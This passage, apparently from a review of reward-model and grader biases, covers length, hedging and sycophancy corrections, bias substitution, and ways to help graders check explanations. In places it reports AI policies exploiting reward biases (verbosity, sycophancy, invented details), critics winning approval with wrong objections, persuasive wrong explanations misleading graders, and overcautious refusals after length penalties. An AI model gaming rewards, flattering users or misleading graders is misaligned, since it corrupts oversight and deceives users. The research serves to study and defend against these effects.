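h_corrected = h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far the response lies in the verbose direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of 1 removes that part completely.

As a toy example, let h be (3, 4), where the first number represents verbosity. The correction turns h into (0, 4). If the reward model computes its score as 0.2 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, the score falls from 2.6 to 2.0. If the first weight is −0.2, so that the reward model penalizes verbosity, the score rises from 1.4 to 2.0. The same procedure can therefore correct a bias in either direction, without the developer having to know the direction beforehand.

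The table supports this. The advantage of verbose solutions almost disappeared for the DeBERTa model, and their disadvantage shrank for all four newer models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper calls this not meaningfully worse, using a margin of five points, but five points is about the spread among the top five models in the ranking.

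The researchers also compared the repair with Huang and colleagues' calibration in best-of-n sampling, with 64 responses to each of 512 requests. When all the requests were pooled, calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same request, and calibration did not reduce the average correlation within requests, which was 0.10 with no correction, 0.116 after calibration and 0.035 after the repair.

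Making the scores less dependent on length barely improved accuracy. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and none of the newer models' accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. For the open-ended requests, the researchers also had to build a new probe instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

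### Hedged answers

The newer models penalized verbosity but still favored confident wording. *One Bias After Another* compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", using questions from four datasets. Adding the hedge to a correct answer reduced how often the reward models scored it above a plainly stated wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

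Removing the direction for hedging nearly eliminated this penalty in all five models. It also revealed a useful distinction between answers a model could identify as correct and those it could not. On the MMLU exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally preferred the plain version of a correct answer about 99% of the time in both cases. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the answer as correct and 34% of the time when it could not.

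A similar correction for explicit ratings of low, medium or high confidence was harder to tune. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the model's preferred rating and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, but fell to almost zero with α at 1.5. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with α at 0.5, but fell to 0.10 with α at 1. Too strong a correction removes the correlation between confidence and accuracy along with the bias, so a developer needs questions with known answers to choose α.

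The hedging test used one fixed phrase in one-sentence answers, which are very different from full explanations that express doubt about particular steps. On RewardBench 2, which has more varied responses, the repair changed a reward model's choice in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty and the ones they replaced 2.4. So the probe also works on ordinary text, but the shift is modest.

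### Why sycophancy resisted the repair

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model had got right without the suggestion, the five models switched to the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The researchers then built a probe for agreement with the user and removed the direction it identified. On one set of questions, this cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B adopted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which the model accepted a correct suggestion when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, removing the direction worsened both measures.

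The probe identifies agreement, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with an incorrect one, using the reward models' activations. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of classifier distinguished hedged from plain answers with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00. The reward models therefore seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one also removes the other.

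Length and hedging biases were easier to correct than the bias toward agreeing with the user, because a reward model that gives no weight to length or hedging is at least tolerable. A reward model that gives no weight to agreement ignores what the user knows. To reward agreement only when the user is right, the model has to be able to work out the answer.

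## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Most of these corrections target one feature, usually length. But a model's longer explanations may also differ in how confident they sound, so removing the reward for length can change confidence too. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for corrections that shift the policy on some other spurious feature without improving its outputs. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on others.

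### Two features that pull against each other

Suppose a starting model hedges more in its longer explanations, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. This is plausible, because models can write longer answers when they are unsure, adding qualifications and elaboration. Measure both features in standard deviations from their averages. The reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence, and β is 1. If both features follow a normal distribution, the ideal policy described earlier moves their averages by

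shift = Σw / β

where w lists the reward model's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the two vary together. With both weights in place, the shifts are

length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75

confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0

Training makes the explanations longer but doesn't change their confidence. The reward for confidence raises confidence by 0.5, but the reward for length lowers it by the same amount, because this model's longer explanations contain more hedging. A developer who examined the trained policy would find a length bias and no sign of a confidence bias, although the reward model has both.

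Now suppose the developer removes the length weight completely:

length: (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25

confidence: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The explanations become slightly shorter than they were before any training, and half a standard deviation more confident. The correction changed the reward model as the developer intended, and the model's weight on confidence is still 0.5. But the length bias had been cancelling the effect of the confidence bias on the policy, so removing it made the explanations more confident.

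The direction of the change depends on the starting model. If its longer explanations tended to be more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, removing the length weight would reduce the shift in confidence from 1 to 0.5.

### A length penalty during training

To see whether this happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with GRPO on a public collection of general requests. A recent Skywork reward model scored the responses. The researchers used length penalties of 0, 4, and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

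They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it give both an answer and the probability that the answer was right. An AI grader checked the answers against the key. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after a user questioned it.

| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 (95% interval) |
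|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

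With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter responses and did as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but it got far fewer trivia questions right. Its confidence rose slightly when it should have fallen. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty is the likely cause. Sycophancy showed no clear trend, perhaps because the starting model already gave up correct answers so often.

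The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the larger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 additional points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence much as the two-feature example does. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the shift. They could do so by checking whether the model gives higher scores to more confident responses when the request and length are the same.

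The explanation also doesn't account for the loss of accuracy, which is by far the larger effect. Accuracy may have fallen because the penalised policy refused more questions, since a refusal would count as a wrong answer. The researchers consider this unlikely but did not count refusals. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The penalised policies still got worse late in training, and overcautious refusals were the main remaining problem. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

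The size of the penalty matters too. Training without one had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although a limit of 256 tokens per response may have restricted the increase. The larger penalty cut responses to well below the starting model's length. The smaller one brought them close to that length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds. It could also mean that a penalty set to restore the original length would do much less harm.

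The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training requests, and its length penalty was fixed in advance rather than estimated from the reward model's bias. The wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy suggests that results varied a lot between seeds. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can damage something other than length, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

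The policy may also have changed in ways the researchers did not measure. Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model by rewriting responses without changing their length. The model gave higher scores for 10 of the 17 features they tried, even though a strong AI grader marked them down. These included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details. In explanations, a shift towards invented details would matter more than a four-point rise in stated confidence.

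### What a correction can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the policy's true quality changes and whether any other spurious feature shifts. The two-feature example can show the main outcomes once quality is added as a third feature. Suppose quality has no correlation with confidence in the starting model, but does have one with length. Removing the length weight of 1 then has these effects, again in standard deviations:

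| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In a contaminated success, the explanations improve overall despite the new confidence bias, so a developer who measured only quality would miss it. Bias substitution also covers cases where confidence changes but quality doesn't. If neither changes, the correction had no meaningful effect.

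The classification counts a shift in either direction, so a correction for length bias that also reduced confidence bias would be classed as a contaminated success. That seems too harsh. A developer should report both the category and the direction in which each feature moved.

Overcorrection can have two causes, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker corrections to tell them apart. If removing a quarter or half of the length weight improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the reward for length was probably useful. Bu and colleagues (2025) reported a possible example of the second cause. Two methods made reward models depend less on length, but more than doubled the models' failure rate on requests where graders wanted the longer answer.

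The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer uses to estimate the bias. The earlier reward model adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A developer who estimates the bias from short answers will find a bias of 0.01 points per token and overcorrect every long explanation, while one who uses only long explanations will find no bias.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

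Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, checking, for example, how often it picks the better response or whether its scores still rise with length. Such tests give identical results for all four rows of the last table, because the rows use the same reward model and the same correction. They differ only in the starting model the developer later trains, which doesn't affect the responses in a fixed test set.

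Lamparth and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines, using four starting models with different correlations. It holds for any score calculated from the fixed responses, even if the developer knows each response's true quality. Testing more features or adding more responses doesn't help, because neither shows how features vary together in the outputs of the model being trained.

Fixed tests can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can't guarantee the outcome. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against each one. Reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench generally produced better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to substantially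 different results.

An exception also applies when the test responses come from the starting model. A developer who knows β can weight each response by e^(r/β), as in the formula for the ideal policy, to estimate what the trained policy will do. This works poorly if training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. In the earlier example where training raised the average length to 450 tokens, a test set of ordinary size would probably contain no response that long.

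Experiments with DPO show that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss much of a reward's length bias. Researchers can calculate the reward that a DPO policy implies from how far training has raised the probability of each response. Park and colleagues (2024) found that this reward was only weakly related to length on the original preference data but substantially related to it on the trained policy's responses. After they added a length penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's own responses in 11 of 12 settings.

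Accuracy tests also don't detect changes in the spread of scores, which affect training the same way a change in β does. Corrections usually change the spread, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two methods from the previous section. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the part of a score that length predicts, and the repair from *One Bias After Another* removes a direction inside the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both that repair and the re-test.

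The re-test includes the best-of-64 comparison on AlpacaEval requests described earlier, in which calibration did not weaken the average correlation between score and length within requests. Separate results for the five reward models show that calibration often reversed the length bias. The win rates in the table compare responses chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, and are adjusted for length using AlpacaEval's method. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

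| Reward model | Correlation with length, uncorrected | After calibration | After repair | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

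After calibration, all three Skywork models went from mildly favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same method left all five reward models favouring longer solutions, and in four of them this bias was stronger than any they had before. The AllenAI model's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Pooled figures would not have shown these changes.

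The repair did better overall, winning more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models. But it had the worst single result, with the AllenAI model, even though that model's scores no longer depended much on length. So reducing a bias within requests doesn't guarantee better choices either.

The comparison may favour the researchers' own method. They built the repair from long and short responses to the same request, which suits best-of-n. They left calibration at its default strength, though Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked better on RewardBench. The calibrated models' win rates were all within two points of 50%, so the effects on quality were small.

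These re-tests show that a correction can pass the test it was designed for and still lead to worse choices. They don't show bias substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other spurious feature in the chosen responses. The losses could equally be due to overcorrection.

### Measuring the trained policy

Under a second theorem, a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. This works because the outcomes are classified only by how average quality and the other spurious features change, and the comparison measures those changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring quality together with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They suggest using best-of-n or a short training run, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting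 models.

Sycophancy can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, after controlling for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. However, the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable relationship with response length. In another study they cite, Beigi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy and found that the other increased too, so sycophancy and length can also rise together.

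Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that met their standard. Five, including the two they re-tested, showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the policy's outputs improved but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's outputs improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

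The survey doesn't show that these methods failed. For example, when Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the length bias, best-of-eight sampling chose better and shorter responses. That is good evidence of an improvement, although it doesn't show whether the chosen responses were also more confident.

Even a developer who meets the standard can rule out shifts only in the features on the list, and averages can hide important changes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and training lowers its confidence in those from 0.8 to 0.7 while raising its confidence in the wrong ones from 0.8 to 0.9. Average confidence stays at 0.8, although the policy is now more confident in its wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues would have caught this in their training experiment because they also measured discrimination, but their definition of bias substitution uses only averages.

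The developer also has to decide which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as spurious in their experiment, even though it predicted which answers were right with an AUC of 0.71 before training. A fall in confidence could be just as harmful as a rise if it made the policy's expressions of uncertainty less informative.

The theorem assumes that the developer can measure quality, which is the hardest quantity to measure. Developers train on graders' preferences largely because they can't measure the quality of explanations directly. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on trivia questions instead, which shows whether answers are right but not whether the reasons for them are sound.

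## Changing what graders see and what they are asked

Correcting a reward model cannot supply information that graders never had. If none of them noticed that 23 × 89 = 2,047, adjusting for length afterward cannot show which explanation was wrong. Before graders label anything, a developer can give them something to check against, make the outputs easier to compare, or ask them a different question. These changes require money or time, and some make graders reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

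### Passages and contrasting explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, intending them to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, or both. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

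GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people's own verdicts were right, split by whether the ordinary explanation of the claim was right.

| What people saw | Explanation right (%) | Explanation wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Contrasting explanations | 73 | 56 |

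When an explanation was wrong, people who read it agreed with it 65% of the time, and they did worse than people who had no help. People who read only the passages did much better on these claims, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the explanation. At the study's minimum pay of $14 an hour, each claim cost about 59 cents to check with the passages and 24 cents with the explanation.

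Showing graders both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than showing the passages alone and lost much of their benefit. The rise from 35% to 43% could be chance (p = 0.15), although the paper's introduction describes it as a significant reduction in over-reliance. The result may be weak because only the explanation came with a verdict. A developer who wants graders to use reference material might therefore show it before the explanation, or ask graders for a provisional answer first.

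Contrasting explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% (p = 0.009) on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims the model got right. At those rates, people reach more correct verdicts overall only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Someone collecting training labels might still accept the trade, because each wrong explanation that a grader approves trains the reward model to favour an error. But 56% is not far above chance, so contrasting explanations mostly stopped the model from misleading people and did little to help them find the truth.

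Each group had only 16 people, each of whom saw about four wrong explanations. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 80.4% with complete evidence and 67.6% with incomplete evidence, so a poor search can mislead the model and leave the grader unable to catch the mistake.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also help a grader by writing a critique that points out faults in an output, or by debating another model that defends the opposite answer. Both methods rely on errors being easier to confirm than to find. A grader could spend several minutes looking for a factor of 2,047, but could check a critique's claim that 23 × 89 = 2,047 with one multiplication.

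Si and colleagues compare their contrasting explanations to a single-turn debate. In 41.8% of cases, participants said they went by which side was more convincing. One participant thought the supporting side was "trying too hard". In another 26.9%, both sides gave the same answer because GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the side it was assigned.

Convincing arguments for the wrong side misled some people. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The refuting explanation correctly put him fifth, while the supporting explanation contained an invented statement that he was third. Both cited Wikipedia and gave the same number of wins. Each side had only one turn, so readers had to choose between two equally confident statements. A second turn would have let each side challenge the other to quote the passage.

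Critiques are explanations too, so graders can judge them by length and confidence. Suppose a valid proof that 127 is prime shows that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide it, stopping there because 13² is greater than 127. A critic could argue at length that the proof is incomplete because it never tests 13, 17 or 19. The objection is wrong, but a grader who doesn't know that it is enough to test primes up to the square root may find it thorough. If a developer trains the critic on graders' approval, objections like this one can receive as much reward as valid ones.

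It would be safer to reward a critic for finding errors the developer already knows about and to penalize it for objecting to correct outputs. The developer could also require each objection to include something a grader can check, such as a calculation or a quotation. This would help less with faults that can't be shown briefly, such as a missing assumption in a long argument.

### Sources and visible contradictions

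*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta always gave an answer, sometimes with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well the response justified its answer.

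| Added to the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Justification rating, correct answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

People often accepted wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people accept both correct and wrong answers more often. Sources alone raised acceptance of correct answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

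The ratings matter more to anyone who pays people to grade explanations. When responses had an explanation but no sources, right and wrong answers received almost the same average rating, so a developer could not have used those ratings to tell them apart. With sources, correct answers scored about half a point higher than wrong ones.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link usually kept the wrong answer. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

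The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources a language model supplies. A policy that chose its own sources during training could also learn to pick ones that look supportive. A developer could avoid this by having a separate search system choose the sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

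They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would help graders catch some errors, but it may help less as training continues. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the policy's explanations sometimes supported both answers before training and usually supported only one afterwards. A developer who rewards consistency may get explanations that are consistent but still wrong.

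### Setting the length in advance

Developers can also reduce the effect of length by asking models for answers of similar length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval requests, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Answers over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 compared each remaining answer with that shortest one, without seeing the limit.

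One advantage of this method is that a model gains nothing by exceeding the limit. AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length, applied afterwards, was easier to influence. The researchers moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length they requested.

However, the new win rate reflects both the quality of answers and whether they obey the length limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%, which reverses the ranking. The two models may have met the limit on different requests, so these figures don't isolate quality either. A developer should report both numbers.

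The same researchers used length limits to create new preference pairs. If graders preferred the longer of two responses, one new pair had a limit that both responses met, and kept the original winner. Another had a limit between the two lengths, so the shorter response now won. Compared with ordinary DPO, training Llama 2 70B on these pairs along with the originals cut limit violations from 65.8% to 7.1% and raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%. The answers improved little apart from their length, since the win rate among those within the limit rose only from about 13.5% to 14.6%.

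A limit also sets only a maximum, so under a 200-word limit a grader may still compare a 60-word explanation with a 190-word one and prefer the longer one. Requiring both to fall within a narrow range would fix this, but a simple answer might then need padding and a difficult proof might lose a step. It makes more sense to set the range for each question according to how much a good explanation needs.

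A second model could also rewrite all outputs in the same tone before graders see them. That would prevent confident wording from influencing graders, but it would also remove useful signs of doubt when the original wording matches the first model's real confidence.

### Asking about errors before quality

A grader can answer a general question about quality from an overall impression. Asking about particular errors first should make the grader look for them, but that isn't enough on its own, because Hosking and colleagues' graders were looking for particular errors and still marked fewer in assertive text. A developer could also ask for evidence, such as the step the answer depends on and how the grader checked it. A grader who can't name that step could mark the explanation as unchecked, which would keep a guess about its correctness out of the training data.

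Soumik (2026) tested a similar change with AI graders in *Judging the Judges*, having five models score responses on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning as part of giving a verdict. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, this changed the models' agreement with the labels by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

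Asking the AI graders to reason step by step before judging raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the MT-Bench labels from 58.0% to 65.2%, but made little difference to the other graders. The effect was larger on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Claude's accuracy on it rose from 74% to 87%. The LLMBar result is more relevant to bias, because the MT-Bench labels may reflect people's preferences for length and tone.

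*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for AI graders comparing summaries. The grader first writes a note on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the source document. The procedure then locks the notes, and the grader has to score each summary from its note alone before ranking the summaries. This prevents the grader from choosing a favourite first and then inventing reasons for it.

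Tapwal and colleagues report that the procedure made rankings and reasons much less sensitive to misleading labels about who wrote each summary. They also report that longer or more confident presentation could sway AI graders even when the summaries were identical. Locking the notes can't remove a bias that affected the grader as it wrote them, but the quotations at least let someone else check whether the source supports each note.

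### Predicting the model's behaviour

All these methods ask graders to judge an explanation. A prediction test instead measures whether the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do. The person sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. The researcher compares that prediction with the model's actual answer.

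A model might explain that 2,047, which is 2¹¹ − 1, is prime because a prime exponent guarantees a prime result. A reader could then predict that the model will also call 2²³ − 1 prime, since 23 is prime. The rule is false, because 2²³ − 1 is 8,388,607, which is divisible by 47. But if the model does call that number prime, the explanation was still informative about the model's behavior, and if it doesn't, the explanation was a poor guide. Prediction tests are therefore useful for studying faithfulness, but someone still has to check correctness separately.

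In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues used a test of this kind in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, with language models writing the related questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, note that the earlier study tested people only with explanations. They added a stage without explanations to measure how much the explanations helped.

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions out of the 700 made at each stage. If the predictions were independent, a rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy would run from −3 to +7 percentage points, so the explanations may not have improved accuracy.

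Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions again, because the explanations always appeared in the second stage. A comparison group that saw the questions twice without explanations would have shown how much. The result still illustrates why a developer shouldn't measure how well an explanation works by graders' confidence in their understanding.

The type of related question affected accuracy more than the explanation did. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82% on questions that added background facts to the original, and from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing, on questions that reversed one of its assumptions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question. They could also distract people, as when one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a participant wrongly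 inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

AI graders gained far more from the same kind of explanation, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the graders matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence that explanations help human readers.

Prediction tests also take a lot of work, because each explanation needs several related questions, the model's answers to them, and predictions from people who have and haven't seen the explanation. They are more practical for evaluating a trained policy than for labelling every preference pair.

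### AI graders with different biases

Replacing human graders with AI models changes the biases, and how they change depends on the model. Soumik tested length bias with 50 pairs of responses, in which one response was expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other without adding facts. The score below is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

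| AI grader | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favoured length. Claude's preference for brevity is much less certain, because −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the expanded versions, which may have made them more appealing to the Gemini graders. In another set of pairs, the shorter response was a complete answer with its end cut off, and all five models chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. They could therefore recognise missing content, and some also rewarded padding.

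These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but replacing one AI grader with another partway through collecting labels can still change the size or direction of the length bias in the data. None of the changes to prompts or procedures that Soumik tested reduced length bias in every model, so developers need to test each grader themselves.

Formatting had a stronger effect than length. When the content was the same, four of the five AI graders preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose by margins of 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o preferred it by 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the other four AI graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

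An unsupported claim of quality can also raise an AI grader's score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a sentence claiming that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Adding a few explanatory phrases or scholarly terms instead raised its scores by less than 0.2 points. Larger models were generally less affected. GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of only 0.02 points across five kinds of favourable change.

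### A seeded audit

Developers can test whether length and confidence affect their grading process by using seeded items, which are explanations whose correctness they already know. They mix these into the ordinary work so that graders, human or AI, can't tell which items are seeded. They write each explanation in eight versions, one for every combination of correct or incorrect, short or long, and hedged or assured. The long versions should add only restatement or background that gives no further reason to believe the answer. No grader should see more than one version of the same item.

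Suppose an audit gives these invented results.

| | Short, hedged | Short, assured | Long, hedged | Long, assured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect explanations accepted (%) | 25 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Correct explanations accepted (%) | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The false positive rate averages 30% for short explanations and 40% for long ones, and the same for hedged and assured ones. The second row is needed because graders could get a low false positive rate by rejecting everything. Here, extra length raises acceptance of correct and incorrect explanations equally, so it makes graders more lenient without helping them tell the two apart.

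A standard formula gives the number of judgements needed to detect a rise from 30% to 40%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356

That is 356 independent judgements of short incorrect explanations and 356 of long ones. The same 712 judgements can also test the effect of confidence if half the explanations of each length are hedged and half are assured. Adding the same number of judgements of correct explanations brings the total to 1,424. At the prices Lambert gives for human comparisons, this would cost from about $1,400 to more than $14,000.

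Smaller effects take many more judgements to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 judgements per group. Testing whether length matters more when the wording is confident takes about four times as many judgements as testing the effect of length alone, if the two differences are the same size.

The formula also assumes independent judgements, which is unlikely when each grader makes many. If each grader judged 20 incorrect explanations, all short or all long, and judgements by the same grader had a correlation of 0.05, the audit would need about 694 judgements per group instead of 356. Giving every grader both short and long explanations avoids much of this increase, because a lenient grader then raises both rates. The developer also needs a good number of different errors, or the result may depend on a few unusual ones.

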